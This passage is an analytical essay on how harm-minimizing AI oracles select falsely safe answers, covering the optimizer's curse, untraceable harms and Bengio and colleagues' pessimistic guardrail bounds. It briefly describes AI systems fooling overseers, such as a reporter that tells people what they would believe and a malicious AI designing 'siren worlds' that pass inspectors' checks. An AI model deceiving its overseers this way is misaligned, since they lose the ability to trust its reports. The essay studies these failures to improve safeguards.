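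But tests usually establish something weaker. Suppose a forecaster overestimates the harm of 999 answers in every 1,000 by 0.005 units, and predicts 0.005 for the remaining answer, whose true harm is 5. The overestimates total 4.995, as does the single underestimate, so the average error is zero. But if ordinary answers all have higher predictions, choosing the lowest prediction selects the bad answer whenever it is among the candidates. The chance of that is 0.1% with one random candidate, about 10% with 100, 63% with 1,000, and over 99% with 5,000.

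Testers could find this error by checking the lowest predictions separately. But a sample of 1,000 answers would contain only about one bad answer, and testers would need to know its true harm.

Strict calibration can also fail when the list differs from the population used in the test. Suppose that, of all the answers to which a forecaster gives a 1% risk of a serious accident, 99% are routine, with a true risk of 0.9%, and 1% are novel, with a true risk of 10.9%. The average true risk is 1%, as predicted. But if the question is hard and the answer must be very useful, the list may contain only novel answers, whose risk the forecaster understates by a factor of about eleven.

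Bengio and colleagues' accuracy guarantee for Scientist AI has a related limit. It covers what they call epistemic caution, roughly not being confident where the exact posterior is not. At their 2% level, for instance, the predictor fails on a harm query if it gives a probability below 1% when the exact posterior gives more than 2%. They prove that the share of deployment queries with such failures goes to zero as training continues, provided the predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all of them. But they call the guarantee "distributional", because a predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on some rare queries.

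If a system drafts only one answer per query, rare forecasting failures affect few of the answers it releases. An oracle that scores a thousand drafts and releases one makes a thousand harm forecasts per release. A failure rate of one in a thousand forecasts could then mean a failure in every released answer, because the oracle tends to select drafts whose predicted harm is falsely low. The chance that the released answer is a failure can be as high as the number of drafts times the failure rate. To guarantee that this chance is no more than 1% with a thousand drafts, the developers would need a failure rate of at most one in 100,000.

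The guarantee also concerns how closely the predictor matches the posterior, not how accurately it predicts the world. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to recognize the relevant hazards. For approximation error, they propose conservative margins and abstaining when uncertainty is large.

### An accurate model with a large bias

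Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that selection can badly mislead people even when their model passes the usual tests. They study a common procedure in which researchers fit a model to past data, use it to choose better decisions, and then use that model or another to estimate how much those decisions will help. They found 55 papers in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that reported such improvements. Fifty-three relied on model predictions for the reported benefit, and 35 of those used the same model that was used to choose the decisions. Twenty-five defended their results by citing the model's accuracy and seven by citing its calibration.

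The simplest counterexample in the paper involves a treatment with a dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line to a peak and then falls to zero at the maximum dose. Suppose the peak is 1, at a dose of 0.99. Researchers assign doses at random, collect unlimited data without measurement error, and fit a straight line through the origin. The line predicts a benefit of 0.995 times the dose. Its typical error is less than 0.06, because it is nearly right except in the last hundredth of the range.

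An optimizer that uses this line picks the maximum dose, where the predicted benefit is 0.995 and the actual benefit is zero. If the benefit is harm prevented, the harm-minimizing rule makes the same mistake.

Sample splitting does not help. Researchers using it choose the decision with a model trained on one part of the data and evaluate it with a model trained on another. That removes the bias from random noise, but here both parts give the same line. Bastani and colleagues describe the line as well calibrated, which is true only loosely, since its highest predictions are completely wrong. An ordinary test would hardly reveal this. If researchers sorted the predictions into ten equal groups, the top group would have an average prediction of 0.945 and an average outcome of 0.909.

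A defender of the Bayesian forecaster can reply that this model violates realizability, the assumption that the true account is among the model's options. No straight line has a peak at 0.99, and a forecaster that also considered bent lines would have found the peak in the data. Bastani and colleagues therefore give a second example that satisfies realizability, in which refugees are assigned to one of two cities, A and B. A refugee's employment outcome depends on one personal characteristic $x$, with an effect of $b$ per unit, and the city makes no difference. Almost all past refugees went to B, so the data cannot show whether $x$ matters everywhere or only in B.

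They fit this model with ridge regression, which keeps coefficients small to avoid overfitting. The fit splits the effect equally between $x$ in general and $x$ in city B. In B the halves add up to $b$, so predictions are accurate for nearly everyone in the data. In A the model predicts an effect of only $b/2$, so people with a negative $x$ seem better off there. Sending them to A raises the predicted average outcome across all refugees by about $0.2b$ but yields no real gain. Retraining on fresh data reliably reproduces the false gain.

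This case is relevant to the proof because ridge regression gives the same answer as a Bayesian posterior mean with a normal prior centred on zero. Shrinkage itself splits the effect in two. The proof still holds in the sense that the error would average out over many worlds drawn from that prior. But the refugees live in one world, where the city makes no difference, and the error there always has the same sign.

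Bastani and colleagues also studied the problem in a realistic simulation of refugee placement in the United States. They generated 33,000 past refugees for training and 1,000 new ones to assign among 43 locations. They constructed the employment outcomes so that no feasible assignment could raise the expected employment rate. An existing placement method nevertheless produced estimated gains of around 60%. The published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%.

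The 60% came from boosted decision trees. Two other model types gave smaller false gains in this simulation, though Bastani and colleagues warn that the ranking changes in other set-ups. Evaluating the assignments with models trained on resampled data reduced the error for the trees but did not remove it. It did not help with a third model, a penalized regression.

The simulation does not show that the real placement methods fail. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, the team behind one of the methods produced new estimates that did not rely on predicted outcomes. Such estimates use only the refugees whose past assignment happened to match the new method's choice. They are unbiased, but in the simulation they were too noisy to be much use. The difficulty is greater for an oracle's answers, because a process that no factory has ever run has no past cases to compare.

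### Whether a better prior is a solution

After each of these failures, one can say the forecaster had the wrong prior or considered too few theories. People have argued for years over whether that makes the Bayesian remedy a solution. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) calls Smith and Winkler's remedy "rather straightforward".

One reader objected that the adjustment only produces new estimates, so either the original estimates were careless or the same problem arises again. Another did not see which prior to use. When someone suggested that a superintelligence might have less trouble than a human, a third reader answered that the universe will always be more complex than any model of it.

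Another reader defended the remedy with a game. There are ten boxes of gold coins, each marked with an estimate of its contents. The first is marked 50, which is exact. The other nine are marked 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, each with an error equal to the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The box marked 60 looks best, but each of the nine boxes with noisy estimates contains 45 coins.

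Shrinkage works here even without a prior chosen in advance. The nine noisy estimates average 48.6, and their spread is barely larger than the dice alone would produce, so the boxes probably contain similar amounts. Pooling the estimates therefore gives the 60 a weight of only about 0.07 and shrinks it to 49.4, just below the exact value of 50. Smith and Winkler suggest a similar approach, a hierarchical prior, which pulls estimates toward a mixture of a prior mean and the average of the estimates.

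Coins can also illustrate how the remedy fails. Suppose someone wants the coin most likely to land heads. One coin is known to land heads 60% of the time. Twenty others are fair, but the chooser does not know this and assumes that every bias is equally likely. If each of the twenty is flipped ten times, any coin with seven heads has a posterior mean of $8/12$, or 67%, so the chooser prefers it to the 60% coin. At least one of the fair coins will get seven or more heads about 98% of the time, so the chooser almost always picks the wrong coin despite following Bayes' rule exactly. With 100 flips per coin, the failure rate falls to about 30%, but adding more coins would raise it again.

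The usual reply is that the chooser simply has a bad prior. Most people know that coins are nearly fair, and anyone who criticizes the choice on that basis is using information the chooser lacks. This is a fair defence of how the chooser reasoned from its prior, but it is less useful to an oracle's operators, who want to know how much harm the released answer will do.

I think a better prior is a real solution when the forecaster has many comparable cases to learn from.

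The solvent example is such a case. If the shared prior were right, the average of the 100 raw estimates for new catalysts should be within a few tenths of 1. It is about 3, roughly eleven standard deviations away, so a forecaster that checked its prior against the estimates would find that new catalysts need a different prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) builds this flexibility into a method for analysing many experiments together. One parameter sets the overall scale of the prior, and a separate factor for each experiment lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments.

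Pooling works here because the errors in the 100 estimates are independent and average out. If the forecaster had overlooked the same toxic by-product in every new process, the average would also be too low, and shrinkage would pull each estimate toward it. To choose the right prior in that case, the operators would already have to know roughly how harmful the new catalysts are, which is what they built the forecaster to find out.

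## Answers whose consequences the forecaster cannot model

For some answers, the forecaster cannot work out what would happen after release, as when it overlooks a toxic by-product in every new process. The harm-minimizing rule still needs a harm estimate for each of these answers, and the outcome depends on where that estimate comes from.

### What makes an answer illegible

Split the true harm of an answer into two parts:

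$$h_i = t_i + r_i.$$

The traced part, $t_i$, is the expected harm through every route the forecaster can follow from the answer's content to its effects on people. The untraced part, $r_i$, is the expected harm through all other routes. Either part can be negative. An answer is illegible if the forecaster cannot work out $r_i$ from the answer's content, and $r_i$ may be large enough to change which candidate does the least harm.

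This definition depends on the forecaster, including its data and computing time, and on the other candidates. It does not depend on whether a person can read the answer:

| | The forecaster can model the consequences | The forecaster cannot model the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| A person can follow the answer | A recipe for bread | "Move your savings to another bank", sent to a million people |
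| A person cannot follow the answer | A compiled program that sorts a list | A new catalyst from a search through millions of molecules |

An answer can also be unreadable and still have predictable consequences. If nobody has the key to an encrypted file, releasing it will only waste some of a few people's time. The advice about savings is easy to understand, but its effect is hard to predict because it depends on how many people follow it and on what they expect everyone else to do.

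*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers answers that an AI system can follow but people cannot. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and it carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict that video correctly, the system must represent somewhere in its computation that the diamond would be gone. The research problem is how to get the system to report this.

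The obvious method is to train a second component, the reporter, on cases simple enough for people to label, but those labels do not determine which of two very different reporters the developers get. One is a direct translator, which outputs what the predictor has inferred, and the other is a human simulator, which outputs what a person would believe after watching the video. Their outputs differ only in cases that people cannot judge, so both fit the labels equally well.

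A harm forecaster that worked like the human simulator would give low forecasts to dangerous answers that look safe to people. The forecasts would be wrong, but the answers are not illegible in the sense used here, because the system has worked out their consequences. Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to failures of this kind. They count a case against a training method only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. If the real cause of an event is beyond human understanding, they accept the system attributing it to chance.

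An honest reporter cannot reveal that a by-product is toxic if the predictor never inferred this, so solving the reporting problem would not solve the problem of illegible answers. Scientist AI addresses the reporting problem by requiring the reasoning behind a forecast to be stated in natural language. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that this is only a partial solution, since the system could still hold beliefs that it cannot express that way.

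### When untraced harm counts as zero

The simplest forecaster adds up the harm it can trace and reports the total, so $\hat h_i = t_i$. Suppose the chemical company's oracle has two candidate processes for making the solvent. The established process has a true harm of 1, all of it traceable. The new process runs at a lower temperature and causes fewer fires, so its traced harm is 0.4. But it produces an untested by-product that will do 2.6 units of harm, which makes its true harm 3.

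The rule releases the new process because its forecast harm is 0.4, compared with 1 for the established process. The new process actually does 3 units of harm, three times as much as the established one, so the forecast is 2.6 units too low. This error arises with only two candidates and no random error. Averaging a thousand runs of the forecaster would still give 0.4, and a second forecaster trained on the same data might well leave out the same by-product.

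Zero is sometimes a fair estimate of the net harm from untraced routes. If these routes prevent as much harm as they cause on average, and their effects are unrelated to the traced harm, the winner's forecast is unbiased. The actual harm may still be far from the forecast, but if the untraced effects are symmetrical, it is as likely to be lower as higher. An untested industrial by-product is more likely to poison a river than to clean it, so zero is too low there. For advice to a million investors, it is much less clear whether the untraced effects are harmful on balance.

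Picking the candidate with the lowest forecast harm favors untraced harm when candidates differ in how much of their harm the forecaster can trace. Suppose 100 processes all have a true harm of 3, but the traced part varies. The process with the lowest forecast is then the one with the most untraced harm. A factory manager whose bonus depends on emissions of listed pollutants might deliberately switch to unlisted ones. Picking the lowest forecast makes the same substitution whenever the list of candidates allows it, without anyone intending it.

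A similar problem arises for whole futures in a thought experiment about "siren worlds". A malicious AI must answer honestly but can choose which possible future worlds to show to human inspectors. A world is too complicated for the inspectors to check more than a small part of it, so the AI designs one that passes all their checks and hides enormous suffering in the rest. Such a world is possible whether or not anyone designs it, so an unrestricted search for the world that inspectors like best could find it even without a malicious AI.

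Siren worlds, which hide their suffering, might be rarer than good worlds because the concealment takes extra machinery. But the thought experiment also includes "marketing worlds", which conceal nothing deliberately and are built to score as highly as possible with the inspectors. A good world is unlikely to have the highest score, because its inhabitants have no reason to spend their time impressing an inspector. Searching fewer worlds is safer but less useful. According to the argument, a thousand random worlds would very probably include no siren or marketing world, but finding a good world would probably require searching at least a trillion.

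This supports the claim that an answer can have hidden harm even if nobody hid it. It does not show how often a search would select such an answer, because nobody knows how common siren worlds are or how their scores compare with those of good worlds. The error also occurs at a different point, because the inspectors misjudge a world that is correctly presented to them, whereas a forecaster with an illegible answer never correctly describes its consequences.

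### When the forecaster uses the average for similar answers

A better forecaster would recognize when it cannot trace an answer's consequences, and would then report the average harm of similar answers. A Bayesian forecaster does roughly this when it can learn nothing from an answer's content except the answer's type.

The result then depends on which processes the forecaster counts as similar. Suppose the average harm is 0.9 for solvent processes in commercial use, 3 for processes in their first year of operation, and 5 for processes with untested by-products. The new process belongs to the second and third groups, and will also belong to the first once the company adopts it. Even if all three averages are accurate, the forecaster will rate the new process as less harmful than the established one, whose harm is 1, only if it uses the commercial average.

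An advantage of using a class average is that every answer in the class gets the same forecast, so the rule cannot favor the answer whose harm is most underestimated. If the candidates are typical of their class, the released answer will on average do as much harm as predicted.

Much of this advantage disappears if the forecaster has many classes with few past cases in each. Suppose there are 50 classes with the same average harm, the harms of individual answers within each class have a standard deviation of 2, and the forecaster has four past cases per class. The error in each class average then has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent and normal, the lowest of the 50 averages is about 2.2 units too low, so the optimizer's curse now applies to classes of answers.

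Christiano and colleagues propose using averages to deal with a kind of influence they do not expect their reporting methods to detect. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips chooses a ten-second ad. Five years later, a viewer decides to spend their time making paperclips, and nothing in their reasoning looks wrong to them. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this future with those in which the viewer watched other ads that seemed equally good beforehand. In almost all of those, the viewer thinks that devoting the world to paperclips would be bad, so the viewer's decision stands out as unusual even if nobody understands how the ad worked.

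They describe this as their current best guess and give a case in which it fails. Suppose people stay sane only in the air they are used to, and small changes in its composition slowly drive them mad. People go mad in most of the possible atmospheres, so madness would count as normal in the comparison. Their remedy is to give more weight to the conditions most like those people are adapted to. This amounts to choosing a better comparison class, which requires knowledge about people and air that the average does not provide.

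### When the forecaster makes a very noisy estimate

The forecaster could also try to estimate the untraced harm, for example by simulating the by-product with guessed toxicity values. Even if such estimates are right on average, they are much noisier than those for well-understood answers. With enough candidates, the rule releases one of the poorly understood answers, as it released a new catalyst in the example with 200 answers.

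A forecaster that is right on average can also omit a harm from most of its forecasts, as if it could not model that harm. The 2026 version of Scientist AI can make a prediction by averaging over a small set of possible explanations proposed by a component called the Explainer. Suppose the missing 2.6 units of harm come from a 1% chance that the by-product gets into groundwater, which would do 260 units of harm. Suppose also that the forecaster draws 20 explanations in proportion to their probability. About 82% of the time, none of the 20 involves groundwater and the forecast is 0.4. The rest of the time, the forecast is at least 13.4.

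These forecasts average 3, which is the correct value. But when the new process competes with an established process at 1, the rule releases the new one only when its forecast is 0.4. With three such new processes and a separate draw for each, at least one has a forecast of 0.4 more than 99% of the time. The company therefore almost always gets a new process, and the forecast for that process is always 2.6 units too low.

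The Explainer could reduce this problem by proposing dangerous explanations more often than their probability warrants and giving them less weight in the average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this kind of reweighting to estimate the harm of a language model's replies. The method can reveal the groundwater risk with far fewer draws, but only if the Explainer can propose the groundwater explanation.

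### Five answers

The following table applies these distinctions to five kinds of answer.

| Answer | Can the forecaster model its consequences? | Likely result | Does the rule favor it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long machine-generated proof | Usually | Mostly harmless | Yes, and usually correctly |
| A design that people build without understanding it | Often not | Possibly very harmful | Yes, if untraced harm counts as zero |
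| Advice that works through many readers | Not reliably | Possibly harmful | Yes, if the forecaster considers each reader separately |
| A deliberately vague reply | Usually | Mostly useless | Yes, unless it fails the usefulness requirement |
| Silence | Its harm is zero by definition | Useless, occasionally harmful | Yes, unless the usefulness requirement excludes it |

Suppose an oracle proves a theorem in four million lines. No mathematician will read them all, but a computer program can check them, and people will then act on the theorem. If they use only the theorem, the forecaster just has to predict what they will do once they know it is true, which is easy for a theorem about the shapes of soap films. The proof is more dangerous if its steps contain a method that people can extract, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break widely used encryption. A forecaster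 that considered only the theorem would miss this danger.

A design is more dangerous because people use all of it, including the parts they do not understand. Christiano and colleagues imagine a future in which training large neural networks on biological data is the best way to understand biology, and people know little about these networks except that they predict well. They also describe an attack that corrupts a computer's memory under innocuous-looking conditions by exploiting a property of transistors that people do not know about. A design could accidentally cause harm through such an unknown property, and it might still pass every test the company runs because the company has no reason to test for that harm.

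The usefulness requirement does not help here, because a design that performs well will pass it. If the forecaster counts untraced harm as zero, the rule may select this design over a familiar one whose faults are all documented. This design is therefore probably the most dangerous of the five answers.

Harm predictors for current language models can have a much narrower target. *ForeSight* (2026) uses a model's internal state after its first token (a word or part of a word) to predict whether the complete reply will be harmful. During training, an external evaluator labels each complete reply as harmful or not. These labels are a sensible target for catching dangerous replies early. But an evaluator could label a blueprint harmless because nothing in its text looks dangerous, and the predictor would learn to predict that label even if the finished machine later poisoned its operators.

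A forecaster may be unable to model the consequences of advice even when each sentence is simple. Suppose a bank's customers ask an oracle whether to move their savings, and it tells them to do so. One customer who follows this advice makes almost no difference, but the bank may collapse if 100,000 do. If each reply raises the chance of collapse by one in 100,000, a guardrail that allows increases of up to one in 10,000 will let every reply through, even though together they could make the collapse nearly certain.

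Bengio and colleagues recognize in their 2026 paper that many releases that are acceptable individually could add up to a larger effect. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that gradually makes many users more vulnerable over a long series of conversations. Their safety argument therefore needs a separate condition on the whole sequence of releases, which the designers have to check or assume. Existing measurements may also miss effects that build up over time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, for example, covers single questions and leaves longer conversations to future work.

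The harm-minimizing rule does not solve the bank's problem. For one customer, the predicted harms of "move your savings" and "leave them where they are" differ by so little that a tiny error determines which one the rule picks. If the forecaster makes the same error for every customer, they all get the same bad advice.

A deliberately vague reply usually has low true harm as well as low predicted harm. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to make a draft reply less harmful, for example by replacing specific directions with a bare statement that something is possible. A method for making a poison from household chemicals becomes a remark that such mixtures exist. This does remove dangerous information, but it also removes most of what would help someone with a legitimate question.

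Vague replies can do harm when readers act on them. If a patient asks how much of a medicine to take and the oracle replies "a moderate amount", the patient has to guess the dose, and the forecaster would need to predict that guess to estimate the harm. The forecaster might predict more harm from a specific dose because it can trace that dose's side effects but misses the overdoses that the vague reply causes.

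The model assigns zero harm to silence even when the forecaster cannot predict what will happen if the oracle says nothing. Suppose an oracle regularly confirms that banks are sound, but gives no answer when a journalist asks about a particular bank. Readers may conclude that the bank is in trouble and withdraw their money.

A polite refusal can have the same effect, but it is a message and so counts as an answer. *From Constitutions to Control* includes refusals among its candidate replies. In the model, the forecaster must estimate a refusal's true harm, and that estimate can be wrong like any other.

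### Whether an answer that nobody understands can do harm

One objection is that an answer nobody understands, such as a page of random characters, does no harm because people cannot follow instructions they cannot read.

This is correct for answers people cannot use, but people often use things they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. A company can send an incomprehensible design to an automated factory, and a programmer can run code without reading it. The usefulness requirement rules out the page of random characters but not the design or the code. So most of the illegible answers that could be selected are ones someone can use.

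The objection does identify a real source of safety, since many illegible answers will have no effect if readers refuse to act on anything they cannot explain. But this safety depends on how readers behave, and it does not help with the advice about savings, which they understand.

### Whether a superintelligent forecaster would have blind spots

Another objection is that these examples involve a mediocre forecaster, and that a superintelligent one would work out that the by-product is toxic and that the bank will collapse.

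Bengio and colleagues make the related claim in their 2025 paper that Scientist AI would become safer and more accurate with more computing power. Its training objective has a single best solution, and more computing power makes the system more likely to come close to it. They also rely on realizability in their 2026 paper, and support this assumption by pointing out that natural language, mathematics and computer code can together express every known scientific theory.

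If the system came close enough to this ideal, it would give some probability to theories in which the by-product is toxic and some to theories in which it is harmless, rather than treat unknown harm as zero. The guardrail would then account for both possibilities. This is a good reply to the example in which the forecaster reported 0.4.

But more computing power cannot fully replace missing evidence. A superintelligent forecaster could probably work out how toxic many chemicals are from their structure. Where the evidence does not settle the question, it would have to rely on the average for similar chemicals, which could be wrong for the chemical in question. It would also struggle to predict events that depend on other AI systems as capable as itself, because it could not fully simulate them.

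Greater capability may not improve every forecast. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) claims that more capable language models make worse forecasts when it matters most. Its data consist of synthetic descriptions of game states, so the claim is at most weak evidence about how a superintelligent forecaster would predict real events.

A more capable oracle can also search through more answers. Suppose an oracle considers 100 candidates, and on average one of them is illegible to its forecaster. An upgrade then cuts the rate of illegible answers to one in 10,000, but the oracle now considers 100,000 candidates, so on average ten are illegible. If the forecaster counts untraced harm as zero, the oracle will choose an illegible answer when even one of them has low enough traced harm.

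The new candidates may also be harder to assess than the old ones. People would probably ask a more capable oracle harder questions, and its best answers would be more likely to rely on mechanisms that nobody has used before. A mathematical proof is usually easier to check than to find. But a search program might find a new chemical in minutes, while predicting its effects could require a model of every organism it reaches.

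The designers could avoid this problem by improving the forecaster without enlarging the search. Both the share and the number of illegible answers would then fall, but the designers would have to give up the better answers that a larger search could find. Christiano and colleagues worry about this kind of trade-off. They warn that if choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences turns out to be very effective, someone may deploy systems that do it despite significant risks.

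## Assuming the worst plausible theory

A forecaster that averages over theories can predict little harm even when a plausible theory predicts a disaster. If it gives a 4% probability to the theory that a solvent's by-product reaches the groundwater, the average includes only 1/25 of the harm that theory predicts. A pessimistic forecaster instead keeps every theory that remains plausible given the data and scores each answer by the highest harm any of them predicts.

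*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows when such an estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The paper is about a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by an AI agent, but the same mathematics applies to releasing an answer.

### A committee with one correct member

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world, all the theories fit the data equally well, and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' harm predictions gives each member an equal vote, and the result can be wrong if the correct member is in the minority. Suppose one member of ten predicts a 30% chance of harm and the other nine predict 0.1%. The average is about 3%, but if the lone member is right, the true chance is 30%. The highest of the ten predictions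 can't be too low, because the correct member's prediction is one of them.

Real theories are not equally plausible, and almost any answer leads to disaster according to some theory. The forecaster therefore needs a rule for which theories to ignore.

### Which theories count as plausible

Bengio and colleagues sort the theories from most to least probable given the data $D$. They keep the $n$-th theory, $\tau_n$, if

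$$P(\tau_n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(\tau_m \mid D).$$

A theory stays if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With $\alpha = 1$, only the most probable theory stays. Lowering $\alpha$ lets in more theories.

Suppose the forecaster has five theories about the by-product of a new solvent process, and the harm in question is a serious poisoning:

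| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| The by-product breaks down within hours | 50% | 0.1% |
| It breaks down within weeks | 30% | 0.2% |
| It stays in the soil | 15% | 1% |
| It reaches the groundwater | 4% | 30% |
| It reaches the groundwater and builds up in fish | 1% | 90% |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first three theories stay and the pessimistic estimate is 1%. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the groundwater theory stays too and the estimate is 30%. With $\alpha = 0.005$, all five stay and the estimate is 90%. Taking the maximum is cautious only if the set of theories is large enough. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the "pessimistic" estimate is lower than the ordinary average over all five theories, which is about 2.4%.

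### When the estimate is high enough

Bengio and colleagues prove two main versions of the bound. Both assume that the theories can be numbered in a list, possibly an infinite one, and that the true theory $\tau^*$ is on the list with a prior probability above zero.

Their Proposition 3.3 also assumes that all the theories are distinct and that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It doesn't use $\alpha$. For an answer $x$ and a harmful event $H$, the forecaster picks the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm,

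$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\, P(H \mid x, \tau, D),$$

and reports that theory's harm prediction. In the table this is the groundwater theory, so the estimate is 30%. Once there is enough data, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

The proof relies on the true theory becoming the most probable one, given enough independent data. From then on, any theory with a larger product of probability and predicted harm must predict more harm than the true theory, because it can't be more probable. However, the proposition doesn't give the amount of data needed, and its assumption of independent data fits poorly with a world that the oracle's own answers keep changing.

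Proposition 4.5 drops the assumption about independent data and uses the set defined by $\alpha$. Let $\delta$ be the acceptable chance that the bound ever fails. If

$$\alpha < \delta \, P(\tau^*),$$

where $P(\tau^*)$ is the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the highest prediction in the set is at least as high as the true probability of harm, at every time and for every possible action.

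The proof relies on the fact that data generated by the true theory rarely make that theory look very implausible. For example, two theories about a fair coin might start out equally probable, the correct one and one that gives heads a 75% chance. After heads, the correct theory's probability falls to 40%. After tails, it rises to 67%. The inverse of that probability starts at 2 and becomes either 2.5 or 1.5, so its average is still 2. In general, this inverse never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price on which nobody can expect to make a profit. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, a buyer could wait for that and profit on average. So the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below a hundredth of its prior is at most 1%. If it never falls that far, the true theory stays in the plausible set, and the highest prediction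 in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

### Why choosing among answers does not break the bound

The proof depends only on whether the true theory is in the set, and the list of candidate answers has no effect on that. Let $h_i(\tau)$ be the harm of answer $a_i$ according to theory $\tau$, and let $U_i$ be the highest such value in the plausible set. If the true theory is in the set, then $h_i \le U_i$ for all the answers at once, including whichever one the rule selects. When the rule releases the answer with the smallest $U_i$,

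$$h_{i^*} \le U_{i^*} = \min_i U_i.$$

This holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$, however many candidates there are. The argument works for any quantity that each theory determines, so it covers both the probability of a harmful event and the difference in harm between an answer and silence.

A separate upper bound for each answer would not be enough. If a thousand such bounds each have a 1% chance of being too low, about ten will be too low, and the harm-minimizing rule is likely to pick one of those ten. Under Proposition 4.5, the whole list has a single 1% chance of failure.

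In the example with new catalysts, searching more candidates led to a more harmful answer when the oracle used raw estimates. With valid pessimistic estimates, adding candidates can lower the smallest $U_i$ but never raise it, and the released answer does no more harm than that $U_i$. The rule may still miss the least harmful answer, because it chooses the one with the least harmful worst case.

All this assumes that the forecaster can compute exactly what each theory predicts. *CIVeX* (2026) covers a case where the predictions are statistical estimates. It proposes a check that allows a language-model agent's action only if the action looks beneficial under every candidate account of cause and effect. If the true account is among them and each estimate has at most a 5% chance of being wrongly favourable, the chance of allowing a harmful action is also at most 5%, however many accounts there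 are.

That result applies to a single action. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) gives a similar rule and adds that if the benefits are estimated, the statistical guarantee must hold for all the actions considered at once. An oracle that estimates the predictions for a thousand drafts therefore needs a much stricter standard for each one, or estimation errors will bring back the optimizer's curse.

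Both papers also stress that their limits apply to the chance that the system acts and does harm, not to the chance of harm given that it acts. Suppose a company applies a 1% limit of this kind to many unrelated questions, and the check releases an answer to only 2% of them. Half of the released answers could then be harmful without exceeding the limit.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a decision problem named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a random reward. Their version has 10 arms, each with ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and each reward is that average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent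 starts out treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely.

If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward one would expect from the best arm, so the most rewarding arms tend to be the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this setup to imitate cases where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail forbids every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a limit, and the episode ends if no arm is left.

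Over 10,000 episodes, they compared four guardrails:

| Guardrail | Estimate of the chance of an explosion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true chance | Almost no explosions with a strict limit, many with a limit of 10% |
| Averaging | The average over all theories | No explosions with a strict limit, frequent ones with a looser limit, generally less reward than cheating |
| Proposition 3.3 | The prediction of the theory with the largest product | Very cautious, although its assumptions do not hold here |
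| Proposition 4.5 | The highest prediction in the plausible set | Depends strongly on $\alpha$ |

The cheating guardrail fails with a 10% limit because small risks add up. An agent that took a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would have a 93% chance of an explosion.

With $\alpha$ close to 1, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail rarely rejected an arm and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

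In another test, the agent picked arms at random with no guardrail and no explosions, and Bengio and colleagues checked how often the pessimistic estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of $\alpha$, this happened much more often than the theory guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large, and the frequent overestimates came from less dangerous actions.

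This is a serious problem for the harm-minimizing rule, which selects answers with the lowest estimates. An estimate that is too high for safe answers and too low for dangerous ones makes the two look alike. The result doesn't contradict the proposition, because the guarantee doesn't cover large values of $\alpha$. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee when $\alpha$ is above about 0.001.

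The experiment shows how the choice of $\alpha$ trades safety against usefulness in a world small enough for exact calculation, where the candidate theories always include the true one. It doesn't test selection for low predicted harm, because the agent favoured arms with high expected reward and the guardrail only removed options.

### If the true theory is not on the list

The bound depends on realizability. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what can happen when the true theory is missing. A coin is fair, but the forecaster considers only two theories, under which heads has a probability of, say, 70% or 30%. As the tosses continue, the forecaster swings between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other, and never settles.

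Suppose an answer does harm if the next toss is heads. Whenever tails have come up six more times than heads, which happens sooner or later, the theory that heads has a 70% chance has a probability of only about 0.6%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, that theory drops out of the plausible set, and the pessimistic estimate falls to 30%, although the true risk is 50%. The estimate is also too low when every theory omits the same route to harm, because the maximum then omits it too.

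Bengio and colleagues mention a fallback for independent data, in which the forecaster's beliefs concentrate on the theories that come closest to the true one in predicting the data. But these theories can still be wrong about unusual answers, so the fallback provides no upper limit on harm.

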